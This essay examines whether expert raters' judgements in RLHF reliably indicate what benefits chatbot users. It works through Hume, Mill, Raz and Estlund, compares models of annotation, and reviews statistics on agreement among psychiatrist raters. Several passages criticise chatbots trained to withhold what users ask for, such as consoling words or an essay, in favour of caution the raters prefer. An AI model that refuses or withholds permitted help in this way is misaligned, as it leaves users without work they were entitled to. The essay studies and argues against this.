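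The ratings may not even express the experts' own approval. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes raters as labelling outputs good or bad under written guidelines on what to prefer. A doctor whose guidelines penalise leaving out "see your doctor" will mark an answer down for the omission even if she thinks the advice is pointless, so her rating depends more on the guidelines than on the answer's quality.

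### Hume's true judges

Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), tried to keep something of both views. He accepted that beauty exists in the mind and not in the object, which seems to make everyone's taste equally good. Yet he thought nobody really believes that all tastes are equal. Ranking the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton would seem as absurd as claiming that a molehill was as high as Tenerife.

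Hume's solution starts with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a cask. Both call it good, but one reports a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the cask is emptied, revealing an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. Hume thinks that works of art likewise contain qualities that human nature makes pleasing or displeasing, and that some people notice them better than others. Good critics need this delicacy, along with good sense, practice, wide comparison and freedom from prejudice. The "joint verdict" of such critics is the standard of taste. On this view, critics detect real features of a work, but those features count as beauties only because human nature makes people enjoy them.

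Nvidia's cleaning rule, which keeps the three closest scores, could have discarded these two tasters' scores. Suppose five people compare this wine with a plainer one. Three notice nothing wrong and score it better by 2, while the two with delicate palates score it worse by 1 and by 2. The rule would keep only the three identical scores, so the data would record a clear preference for the wine with the key in it.

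The critics Hume describes also work under conditions that a paid rater may not have. They read a work more than once, because a first reading brings a "flutter or hurry of thought" and because florid writing often pleases at first and then loses its appeal. They judge a speech from the position of its intended audience, and every work by how well it serves its purpose, which for history is to instruct and for poetry is to please. By that standard, a historian rating an essay written to teach a student should judge it by how well it teaches that student.

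Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, quotes Peter Kivy's summary of the charge that Hume argues in a circle. It says that good works are those that good critics approve of, good critics are those with Hume's five qualities, and critics with those qualities are the ones who approve of good works. Good sense and freedom from prejudice escape the circle, since we can test them on matters of fact. Delicacy is harder to test, because we seem to need to know which works are good before we can tell who responds to them properly. Jeffrey Wieand replied that this only makes the judges hard to find, and that their verdicts might settle what is beautiful even if nobody could identify the judges. Windsor thinks this would leave us with no reason to believe that a standard exists.

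Windsor's own reply is better, which is that Hume can identify good works by the test of time, without judges. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome, and still pleased readers in Paris and London two thousand years later. Critics can draw general rules from such works and use the rules to check whose taste is delicate, as the key proved the two tasters right.

This avoids the circularity for literature, but a chatbot's answer never faces the test of time, because usually only one person reads it, once. Even if an editor proved her taste on the classics, a developer would still have to assume that it carries over to a 200-word eulogy. Practical answers are easier to judge, because a user can soon see whether a tap has stopped dripping.

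Hume also thought that some differences of taste are nobody's fault and that no standard can settle them. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and some people like concise writing while others like it expansive. A reward model trained on comparisons doesn't separate these differences from those a standard can settle, so it learns a majority's taste for short answers in the same way as it learns to prefer answers that give correct doses.

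### Mill's competent judges

Mill gives his competent judges, who have experienced two pleasures and choose between them, even more authority than Hume gives his critics. In *Utilitarianism*, Mill holds that the majority decides if the judges disagree, and that their verdict is final because no one else can judge. He says that even with two pains, only people who have felt both can judge which is worse.

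This argument favours experienced users over professionals. A patient who has been given both a blunt and a gentle explanation of heart failure is a more competent judge of which was better to receive than a cardiologist who has never been ill and so has received neither. A writing teacher has a stronger claim than the cardiologist, having once been a student.

Mill's account can also be accused of circularity. Many people who love poetry when young later sink into idleness, so they seem to prefer the lower pleasure despite knowing both. Mill answers that they had already lost the capacity for nobler feelings, which he calls "a very tender plant". But if choosing the lower pleasure proves that someone has lost this capacity, no competent judge can ever prefer the lower pleasure. A developer would make the same mistake by dismissing every rater who disliked the current model's answers.

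The charge of circularity is fair if Mill is defining competence by the choice. But he seems to be making a factual claim about what happens to people, which we could test by checking whether a lapsed reader still follows and enjoys a poem before asking whether she would rather watch television. The argument would then no longer be circular, but Mill would have to accept the result if she still enjoyed the poem and chose television.

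The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy* points out that Mill explains the competent judges' preference by their sense of dignity. They prefer a life that uses their higher faculties because they see value in it, just as Socrates thought that the gods love what is pious because it is pious. On this reading, their preference is evidence of value and doesn't create it. This fits badly with Mill's hedonism, and it weakens his claim that the judges' verdict can't be appealed, since other evidence could outweigh it. But it is the more useful reading for defending expert ratings, because it lets judges be right about a value that doesn't depend on their approval.

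### A better-informed version of the user

Ideal-adviser theories also hold that approval makes something good for you, but the approval must come from your own better-informed self. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller with an upset stomach who craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk will make him feel worse. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, who knows everything about Lonnie's body and circumstances and reasons perfectly. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for Lonnie.

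David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubts that anyone could have the information such an adviser needs. To compare possible lives, the adviser must know what each is like from the inside, and descriptions may not convey that. Living the lives in turn doesn't solve the problem, because someone who remembers city life can't find out what it is like to have known only a village. If the adviser instead forgot each life before starting the next and recovered all the memories at the end, it is hard to see why we should trust their judgement.

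Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), raises the related worry that absorbing so much experience would change the adviser's personality as well as their knowledge. The resulting person might be so unlike you that their wishes would have no special claim to define what is good for you. These objections are serious when the choice is between whole ways of life, but they matter much less for Lonnie, who needs to know one fact about milk.

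Even if ideal-adviser theories are right, they do not license a stranger's approval. A speechwriter with forty years' experience is not the nervous father with more information. She can help to predict what he would want if he knew more, and she will probably do this well when the question is which jokes fall flat and badly when it is whether he wants to say something of his own. Her approval is then evidence about his idealised approval, and it can be mistaken. (Whether a correct prediction would entitle her to decide for him is a separate question about authority.)

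### Human endorsement as a definition

Some AI safety researchers define human values partly by what humans would endorse. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, argues that human oversight remains critical as AI systems take on harder tasks. When a reader objected that people judge their own values inconsistently, Bridgers replied that "humans are definitionally the source of information about human values". People can misjudge what their values imply when they are rushed or lack expertise. But Bridgers argues that if no human would endorse an AI's action even under the best conditions, the action is by definition not in line with human values.

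The reader answered that a sufficiently capable AI could predict what a committee of reviewers would decide, so the committee wouldn't need to meet. Bridgers asked how anyone would know the predictions were accurate without asking people. Bridgers' question is a good reason to keep asking people, but it doesn't show that their answers are always right.

The definition is hard to dispute as a claim about values, because a value that no human holds or would come to hold is not a human value. But it only rules out answers that nobody would endorse, so an answer that one doctor endorses and every patient hates would pass. It also concerns values rather than benefit. A patient who values her independence may endorse an answer that tells her she can stop taking her heart tablets, but whether stopping is good for her depends on the condition of her heart.

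The phrase "best conditions" also brings back Socrates' question. If the best conditions are those in which people judge most accurately, then something other than their endorsement must make a judgement accurate. If the conditions are a fixed list, such as plenty of time, discussion and access to evidence, then people who have all of them might still be wrong. The view that expert judgement detects excellence also fits the team's own experiments. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied fact-checking, where a human rating can be right or wrong, in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a paper from the same project. They found that combining human and AI ratings beat either alone.

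### How an outsider can tell whom to trust

If ratings are evidence, developers have to know whose ratings to trust in subjects they don't understand. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) defines an expert as someone with an extensive stock of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to apply them to new questions. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between experts: how well each answers the other's arguments, how many other experts agree, what credentials they hold, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right.

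Developers rely heavily on credentials and agreement. Credentials are themselves a kind of agreement, since established experts award them to people who have mastered the accepted methods and facts. And agreement can be worth less than it appears. Suppose that an expert would call answer A safer 80% of the time if it is safer and 20% of the time if it isn't. Starting from even odds, her verdict raises the probability that A is safer to 80%. If an equally good expert reaches the same verdict independently, the odds rise from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, or about 94%. Goldman's general rule is that a second expert, Y, who agrees with the first, X, multiplies the odds by

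P(Y agrees ∣ X believes it and it is true) / P(Y agrees ∣ X believes it and it is false).

If Y is as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right, this ratio is 1, and the probability stays at 80% no matter how many such followers agree. Raters who learned from the same textbooks and work under the same guidelines probably fall somewhere between this case and full independence, so three matching judgements may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

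Goldman adds that a bias shared by a whole field is especially hard for outsiders to see, while financial interests are easier to spot. He cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profits had unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies.

An expert's track record may be the best evidence of expertise, although a novice seems unable to tell when the expert has been right. Goldman answers that questions too hard for novices now can become easy for them later. Only specialists can now predict whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. Similarly, someone who can't repair an air conditioner can feel whether it works after a repair. Once novices have verified a few experts in this way, they have some reason to trust the people those experts train or recommend.

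Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that Goldman's tests can do this much. He thinks we use them to extend trust we already have, and that settling a real dispute with them would take expertise we lack. Scientists constantly and properly rely on one another, so an outsider can't easily tell healthy reliance from groupthink. Levy is right about counting experts. His objection is weaker where everyone can see the outcome, as with the air conditioner, but for most ratings of chatbot answers, nobody checks the outcome.

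### What experts have had a chance to learn

Track records show whether someone has a skill, and *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) examines how people acquire one. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgement goes wrong, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders whose quick decisions were usually good. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Both concluded that skilled intuition needs an environment regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

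Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some can recognise a dangerous infection before blood tests do. Long-range political forecasters, who don't meet them, did no better than untrained newspaper readers in one large study. Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century physician was good at predicting which patients on his ward would develop typhoid, but he was giving them the disease himself, because he checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue and didn't wash his hands. His predictions kept coming true, so he had no reason to doubt his skill. Kahneman and Klein also warn against treating an expert's confidence as a sign of accuracy, because people can't tell where their intuitions come from and often feel confident when their information is consistent, even if it is poor.

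Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues that experts have much the same biases as novices and, under uncertainty, are not significantly more likely to be right. This claim is too sweeping, given the example of the nurses. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report a consensus since the 1990s that expertise is real but develops only under conditions that can be specified. Professionals can also be expert at some parts of their job and not others, which Kahneman and Klein call *fractionated expertise*. Auditors, for example, may be good with accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud.

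(These conditions concern intuition, and raters can also look things up and check arithmetic. But looking things up rarely settles which of two sound answers will do a stranger more good, so raters have to fall back on intuition there.)

A model of an expert can outperform the expert. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, 29 clinicians used personality-test profiles to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. A simple statistical model of each clinician's judgements was almost always more accurate on new cases than the clinician, because it applied the same weights every time. Reward models may also improve on their raters by smoothing out inconsistency. But they would still reproduce the raters' biases, and they can't learn what helps people from raters whose experience never revealed it.

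A radiologist who reads a shadow on a scan as cancer gets good feedback, because a biopsy can confirm or refute her reading within weeks. Feedback on her misses is worse, because a tumour she overlooks may turn up three years later at another hospital. The feedback can also mislead her about benefit. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have troubled the patient. When she finds one, the biopsy proves her right and the case looks like a success, even though the patient has an operation that does no good.

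A psychotherapist can see within seconds whether a remark has upset a client, but Kahneman and Klein note that feedback on therapists' longer-term failures is delayed, sparse and ambiguous. A client who stops coming may have recovered, given up or switched to a cheaper therapist. Many people also start therapy at their lowest point and would have felt somewhat better without it. A therapist who rates replies to a bereaved woman therefore has more relevant experience of what will comfort her tonight than of what will help her over the next year.

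**A teacher** is better placed than either if benefit includes learning, because teachers see marked work within days and teach the same pupils all year. But a generous hint can help a pupil finish today's exercise and still leave them stuck next month, and a teacher discovers this only by setting the problem again without the hint. Teachers seldom find out how useful a skill is to a former pupil at thirty.

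A literary editor gets feedback from sales figures, reviews, prizes and readers' letters, nearly all of it about approval. This may make her good at predicting what other people will admire or enjoy, and a hedonist would count that enjoyment as part of the benefit of reading. She learns much less from it about whether a book deepened anyone's sympathy or powers of attention, which is what a perfectionist would want to know.

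Rating a chatbot's answer also differs from the work all four normally do. When rating, they judge a text written for someone they will never meet, and they don't find out what happened next.

### When a rating is evidence

Experts can use feedback that other people gathered. A doctor can't see which of her patients would have had a stroke without their blood-pressure tablets, but she can know that the tablets prevent strokes because randomised trials compared people who took them with people who didn't. When she rates an answer, her score can combine this knowledge, which comes from thousands of patients, with a sense that the answer is reassuringly thorough, which may come only from training and habit.

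The odds used above for agreement can also test a single rating. Approval is evidence of benefit only if experts are more likely to approve of an answer when it helps than when it doesn't. In an invented example, doctors approve of 90% of the answers that help their readers and 30% of those that don't. The ratio of these rates is 3, so if half of all answers help, approval raises the chance that an answer helps from 50% to 75%. If editors approve of 70% of helpful and unhelpful answers alike, the ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 50%. The editors' ratings would then express approval without indicating benefit, even if the editors were sincere, consistent and unanimous.

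For the ratio to exceed 1, an answer's benefit must depend on something other than its rating, raters must respond to signs of benefit that they or others have checked against results, and their guidelines must let them report what they notice. Developers can easily test part of this by inserting a wrong dose into a fluent answer and seeing whether doctors mark it down. This shows whether raters detect a known error, but finding out whether they detect benefit requires following up the people who received the answers and checking whether those who got higher-rated ones did better.

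## What gives raters the right to decide for users

Even if doctors' ratings predicted benefit perfectly, users could still object that they never asked these doctors to judge what was good for them. A student who wants an essay and gets a tutor's questions instead might agree that the questions are better for him and still ask why someone else made that decision.

*Authority* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004) distinguishes two kinds of authority. A theoretical authority gives you a reason to believe something, as a doctor does when diagnosing your illness. A practical authority gives you a reason to act, as a judge does when ordering you to pay a fine, even if you think the ruling is wrong. Experts have some theoretical authority in their subjects. Whether raters have any practical authority depends partly on what developers hire them to do, which developers rarely specify.

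### Three jobs a rater might be doing

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three jobs that raters might do. Under the *extension* model, raters apply the designers' own preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge, so the designers can overrule any rater who gets their preferences wrong. Under the *evidence* model, raters supply independent information about facts or about what a community believes or prefers. Under the *authority* model, raters represent the public and form a kind of "mini-legislature", whose decisions give developers a reason to act even when the developers disagree.

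Each job calls for a different way of running the project.

| Model | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check ratings | How to combine ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare them with the designers' own labels or with one another | One verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | See whether raters agree | One verdict is usually enough |
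| Evidence about preferences | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Don't use agreement or the designers' labels | Keep the proportions on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative sample of the public | Should the system be able to produce this? | Don't use agreement or the designers' labels | Depends on what is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

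The raters' role also determines what their disagreement means. If they are reporting a fact, an outlying score may be a mistake. If they are voting as representatives, dropping that score, as Nvidia's team did, discards the vote of someone with an unusual opinion.

Coyne calls mixing extension with authority flatly inconsistent. A developer that removes raters for disagreeing with it destroys the independence their authority depends on. Mixing extension with evidence usually fails too, because raters can't aim at both the designers' opinion and the truth when the two differ. The exception is when the designers only want raters to find the truth. Evidence and authority combine more easily. For example, people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because trials tend to find the truth and because the court chose the jurors at random.

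Hiring raters for their expertise fits the evidence model. Coyne's example is a question about medication dosage, which has a factual answer that the designers are no better at finding than the raters. But raters chosen for their expertise don't represent the public. The 260 physicians in OpenAI's network may represent medical opinion well, but recruiting more physicians would not make them a cross-section of patients. On Coyne's account, even a representative panel would have authority mainly over the developer, which probably has to consent to that authority. The panel could oblige the developer to train the chatbot differently, but it could not oblige users to do anything.

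### When deferring to an expert serves the user

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz explains how expertise can support practical authority. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz (2006) restates his theory that authority is a service to the people subject to it and must meet two conditions. The *normal justification thesis* requires that people act better on the reasons they already have by following the authority than by relying on their own judgement. The *independence condition* requires that, on the matter in question, acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself.

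Raz illustrates this with laws on medicines. Most of us can't judge which drugs are dangerous, so we avoid harm more reliably by following rules that experts helped write. If the rules served drug companies instead of patients, they might lose their authority. Similarly, a woman with diabetes already has reason to keep her blood sugar within a safe range. If she does this better by following a chatbot than by using her own calculations, the thesis holds for the chatbot's advice on blood sugar. It would not hold for advice the developer designed to keep her subscribed, because that is the developer's goal and not hers.

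Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, adds that people must be able to tell who the expert is. Deferring to an expert is meant to make up for a person's own poor judgement, but it can't if their judgement of whom to trust is just as poor. Suppose a chatbot correctly answers 90% of the questions its raters understood well and 30% of the rest. A user who would be right 70% of the time alone, and can't tell which questions the raters understood well, does better by always deferring only if they understood more than two-thirds of her questions well.

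Two of Goldman's tests, credentials and track record, can help a patient choose a doctor. Viehoff points out that a track record helps much less with moral judgement, because I can check someone's moral record only against my own considered opinion. Chatbot users have less evidence than patients do. They usually can't look up who rated the answers, and the chatbot may write just as fluently about questions its raters understood badly.

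### Why being right is not enough

In *Democratic Authority*, the political philosopher David Estlund (2007) calls it the *expert/boss fallacy* to conclude that people may rule because they know more about which political decisions are better. He accepts that some decisions are better than others and that some people know more about which ones are, but he asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even a doctor's right to treat us comes mainly from our consent, so a surgeon who is right that we need an operation still can't perform it against our will.

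Estlund developed the point in *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan. He considers the principle that whoever knows best may make and enforce the laws. Under that principle, finding out whether Catholics were correct would settle whether they had a right to rule everyone else. Estlund proposes instead that a claim to expertise justifies political power only if the claim is acceptable to a wide range of reasonable people, including many who are mistaken. Viehoff notes that critics doubt there is a principled way to decide whose views count as reasonable.

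Caplan argues in *The Circularity of General Acceptability* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best", if true, is a more satisfactory justification than "because there are more of us". This is a good challenge to proposals to replace expert raters with ordinary users. Training a reward model on users' votes gives a user the answers other users liked, and the fact that they outnumber her gives them no more right than a doctor has to decide for her.

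*The Limits of Razian Authority* describes Scott Hershovitz's objection to Raz's theory, which is similar to Estlund's. Hershovitz argues that the normal justification thesis would make a rational and expert dictator legitimate, because it puts no limits on how someone comes to hold power. For chatbots, Raz and Estlund agree on most cases, because a user who asks for help with something she cannot judge herself has consented and benefits from deferring. They are more likely to disagree when following an expert would benefit someone who has not agreed to it.

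Viehoff also distinguishes between obeying someone because they are an expert and appointing an expert to an office that has authority for other reasons. A city may make an engineer its bridge inspector because of her knowledge, but her power to close unsafe bridges comes from the office. The second case is the most plausible account of expert raters. A developer may decide, within limits, how its own product behaves, and it can reasonably delegate some of those decisions to doctors. But it can't give raters more authority than it has, and owning a chatbot doesn't give it the right to decide how users live.

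### A dose, a career and a bereavement

A man with kidney disease asks how much of a painkiller he can safely take in a day. He already has reason to avoid an overdose, a pharmacist's answer is more reliable than his guess, and he gains little by working it out alone, so both of Raz's conditions hold. Estlund's question matters little here because the man asked for the answer and nobody is forcing him to follow it.

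But the expert's authority is conditional. Viehoff gives the example of a plane passenger who has a heart attack. A doctor who can't perform the resuscitation himself tells a bystander what to do. The bystander should obey, but only because he already had a duty to save the passenger, and the doctor needn't be an expert on whether that duty exists. Likewise, the pharmacist knows how much of the painkiller is safe, but not whether relief is worth the side effects to this man. Raz contrasts rules on drug safety with the decision to undergo treatment, which people may well feel they must make themselves. So a rubric that deducts points for an unsafe dose stays within the expert's authority, but one that rewards answers for urging the man to take the drug may not.

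The career choice is harder. A 34-year-old nurse asks whether she should retrain as a carpenter, and the career advisers who rate the answers prefer the one that tells her to stay in nursing. They probably know more than she does about wages, training and vacancies, so she would do well to defer to them on those points. But they don't know how much security she would be willing to give up for work she enjoys. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, argues that people may be unable to tell whether Raz's conditions for legitimate authority hold, because they can't always compare the value of a better decision with the value of making it themselves. The nurse may be unable to make that comparison.

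Raz accepts that the two values sometimes can't be compared, and that it is then indeterminate whether someone is subject to an authority. But he thinks some choices clearly belong to the person making them. In many cultures, for example, nobody else can choose your spouse for you. He also thinks we are not fully ourselves if agents, automata or superiors make too many of our decisions. A change of career is similar enough to choosing a spouse that the advisers' preference shouldn't settle it, even if they correctly predict that she would regret leaving.

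The chatbot should still give an opinion. She asked for one, and raters who marked down every frank recommendation would be imposing a preference of their own. The problem is scale, because a human adviser who favours caution influences a few hundred clients, who could have gone to someone else, while a reward model that has learned the same caution can push every nurse who asks in the same direction.

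The bereaved man asks for a few words to help him through the night after his brother's death. One answer gives him those words, while the other offers a sentence of sympathy, asks who is with him and recommends counselling. Therapists may prefer the second answer, and they may be right that counselling would help. But he is in a better position to judge what comforts him, and therapists get poor feedback on how their clients do in the long run, as explained above. It is therefore doubtful that therapists meet Raz's first condition here. On Estlund's argument, even a therapist who is correct about counselling has a reason to recommend it, but that does not give them the right to withhold the words he asked for.

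If a user writes that he is planning to kill himself, keeping him alive matters more than leaving him to decide alone, so Raz's independence condition holds. It is also hard to think of anyone with a reasonable point of view who would object to a reply urging him to get emergency help.

### Paternalism, and whether a company is like a state

*Paternalism* means interfering with people's choices for their own good without their consent. Expert ratings can lead to paternalism when they train a chatbot to give users what experts think they need instead of what they ask for. Perfectionists are especially open to this charge because they hold that a person's life can go better in ways the person doesn't want. Coyne warns that the extension model "risks elitism and paternalism" because it gives a few designers the power to decide. Adding a few hundred professionals whom the designers picked doesn't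 remove that risk.

Liberals have a related objection to perfectionism in politics. Reasonable citizens disagree about what makes a life good, so the state shouldn't use its power to promote one answer, even if that answer is true. Estlund, drawing on John Rawls, argues that even if a pope had "a pipeline to God's will", it would not follow that the state could coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. The objection can therefore hold even if perfectionism is the correct theory of benefit. A perfectionist can reply that public schools and museums already promote disputed ideas of what is worth knowing or seeing, and that most people accept them.

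The objection also probably doesn't apply to companies. Estlund is concerned with commands that a state may enforce by jailing people, and a chatbot can't jail or tax anyone. A bookseller who stocks only serious literature may be snobbish, but she doesn't wrong her customers. Coyne similarly thinks that developers' property rights, and perhaps their interest in free speech, give them some say over how their products talk to people. The liberal objection is stronger when a state school or benefits office makes people use a particular chatbot, because the state is then imposing the raters' preferences on them.

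Developers can also say that users consent by choosing the product. A. John Simmons's conditions for tacit consent, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, are demanding: everyone must understand that the act counts as consent, it must be clear how to give it, consenting must be easy, and refusing must not be too burdensome. Anyone can close a chatbot, so refusing is usually little burden. But few users know who rated the answers or what the raters were told to reward, and as Estlund observes, you can't consent to something without realising it. Using a chatbot therefore doesn't show that someone accepts a stranger's view of what is good for them. A student who switches on a clearly labelled tutoring mode does accept such a view to some extent, and has little ground for complaint if it won't write his essay.

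Refusing is sometimes hard. David Hume compared citizens who can't afford to emigrate to a man carried onto a ship who can leave only by jumping into a stormy sea. Staying aboard doesn't show that he accepts the captain's authority. A pupil whose school provides one chatbot and bans the others is in a similar but much milder position.

Competition between products would help if the products reflected different views of what is good for users. But a user who switches companies gets little variety if both companies hire the same kinds of professionals through the same agencies.

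Training on expert ratings is much easier to justify when it adds the expert's view to what the user asked for than when it replaces the request. Defenders can also argue that a chatbot only gives advice, which users can ignore. This is a good reply when the chatbot adds something, such as a suggestion to see a counsellor, but a poor one when training has taught it to leave something out. The student who ignores the tutor's questions still doesn't get an essay, and the bereaved man can't read what the chatbot was trained not to write.

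### Who holds the power in practice

Raters have much less power than this debate might suggest, because the developer picks them and writes their instructions. Coyne quotes the rules for InstructGPT, a model OpenAI trained with human feedback in 2022. Its researchers stated the extension model with unusual candour: "We are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They wrote the labelling instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They also compared applicants' rankings with their own, and treated agreement below 75% as grounds for a "soft" rejection.

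An Anthropic team took a different approach in the same year, letting crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and not selecting them for agreement. Coyne classes this as evidence, although the team also ran a chat channel about hard cases, which let its own views influence the raters. Both examples are four years old and predate much of the hiring of specialists. But a developer that hires cardiologists still chooses which ones and can tell them what to reward.

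Coyne worries that a company can advertise its reliance on independent experts while keeping control of what they reward. He calls this "responsibility laundering", because blame for a harmful answer then appears to fall partly on the experts. The extension model has some merit here, because a developer that openly treats the ratings as its own preferences is clearly responsible for the results.

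The choice of raters affects how a model behaves, because a model can pick up differences between the groups that rate it. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of AI answers to prompts about gender from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. They trained separate copies of seven models on different groups' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings wrote less toxic answers than those trained on men's, by about 3 percentage points. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives', or on white raters' instead of Black raters', raised scores for emotional awareness by about 5 points. Another AI did the scoring, and it agreed with human experts 85% of the time. The effects are modest, and the study compared demographic groups of lay raters rather than experts with lay people.

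In Ali and colleagues' study, the method of combining ratings affected toxicity more than the raters' gender did. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their scale, compared with 0.158 for training on the majority's verdict. The 0.084 gap is more than twice the 0.035 difference between training on women's and men's ratings. Keeping only the answers on which all raters agreed reduced toxicity by just 0.039, but raters disagreed about 85% of the answers, so this rule also discarded most of the data. Even with a perfectly representative panel, a developer could change the result by choosing how to combine the ratings.

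Coyne recommends a separate training pipeline for each kind of question. Physicians would judge doses, the developer would settle the chatbot's tone, and a representative sample of the public would decide how it handles political controversies. In a related approach, Collective Constitutional AI, a representative group writes principles for an AI to apply. Either approach would give experts a say in what they know about without making them judges of everything else. But most answers raise several kinds of question at once, so someone has to decide how much each judgement counts. Coyne suggests developers could also hand this decision to representatives of the public. Until they do, the developer decides how far a doctor's caution outweighs a patient's wish for a direct answer.

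## How far experts agree, and how well a reward model learns their judgement

A reward model can reproduce expert judgement only if experts share one. If one cardiologist gives an answer 2 out of 5 and another gives it 5, no model can predict both scores from the text alone, and the developer has to decide how to handle the difference. The premise that a reward model can learn expert judgement therefore depends first on how far experts agree, and then on how well the model predicts what they agree on.

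### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is how far repeated or independent ratings agree. *Validity* is how far ratings measure what we want to know. A teacher who marks essays by their handwriting may give each essay the same mark every time, so the marks are reliable but not valid as a measure of argument.

For scores on a scale, researchers often report the *intraclass correlation* (ICC):

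ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between raters + remaining variance)

The ICC is 1 if all raters give each answer the same score, and about 0 if the scores have nothing to do with which answer the raters were reading. A common guide calls anything below 0.40 poor and anything from 0.75 up excellent. For categories such as pass and fail, researchers use *kappa*, which discounts agreement that would happen by luck:

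kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two doctors who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time. If two doctors with those pass rates agree on 85% of answers, their kappa is 0.03 / 0.18, or 0.17. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, and it can handle more than two raters and other kinds of scale.

Low reliability limits validity. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus random error. Reliability is then the share of the variance in scores that comes from quality, and the correlation between scores and quality is the square root of that share. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of a personality test with a reliability of 0.40, which can't correlate above 0.63 with any outcome. For a single rater with an ICC of 0.30, the limit is √0.30, or about 0.55.

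Averaging several raters raises the limit, because random errors partly cancel. The reliability of an average of k raters is

k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC).

For three raters with an ICC of 0.30, the reliability of their average rating is 0.90 / 1.60, or 0.56, and the limit rises to 0.75. With ten raters, the limit would be 0.90.

All this assumes that the errors are random. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of AI judges against workers' ratings, derives a limit of 0.30 in this way but warns that it depends on the theory's assumptions. Those assumptions fail when raters judge by different criteria. Suppose doctor A scores answers exactly by how much they help patients, doctor B by how well they protect the hospital from lawsuits, and doctor C by how warm they sound, and that these three qualities are unrelated. The doctors' scores don't correlate, so the formula gives each doctor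 a limit of zero. Yet A's scores correlate perfectly with benefit. The average of all three doctors' scores (with equal spreads) has a correlation with benefit of only 0.58, and adding more doctors like B would lower it further.

In the formula, "true quality" means whatever the raters' scores have in common. If all three doctors scored answers by length, they would agree perfectly and the limit would be 1, whether or not long answers helped anyone.

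### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested how far experts agree when rating AI answers about mental health, where bad advice can be fatal. Four AI models each answered 90 invented messages that varied in the severity of the problem and how openly the writer described it. Three certified psychiatrists trained for 90 minutes to apply a written rubric in the same way. They then independently scored all 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written each answer.

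| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, three raters averaged | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
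| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

Every single-rater figure is poor, and averaging all three psychiatrists brings none of the factors up to 0.60, where the guide's "good" range begins.

Jafari and colleagues report the worst disagreement on suicide and self-harm. Scores for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts differed from the three psychiatrists' average by 0.598 points, compared with 0.461 for answers about ADHD. The figure for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations was slightly higher, at 0.602. The gap between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be chance, but it is only about 0.14 points. It is more worrying that the psychiatrists agreed so little about any of these subjects.

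In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a different outlook. Expert A put safety first and passed most answers that couldn't hurt someone. Expert B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and failed safe answers that were cold enough to make someone close the chat. Expert C stressed culture and circumstances. Because a chatbot knows so little about either, C gave high marks for boundaries only when the answer reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few did, so C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for boundaries. On the same factor, A was satisfied if an answer didn't pretend to be therapy and suggested professional help.

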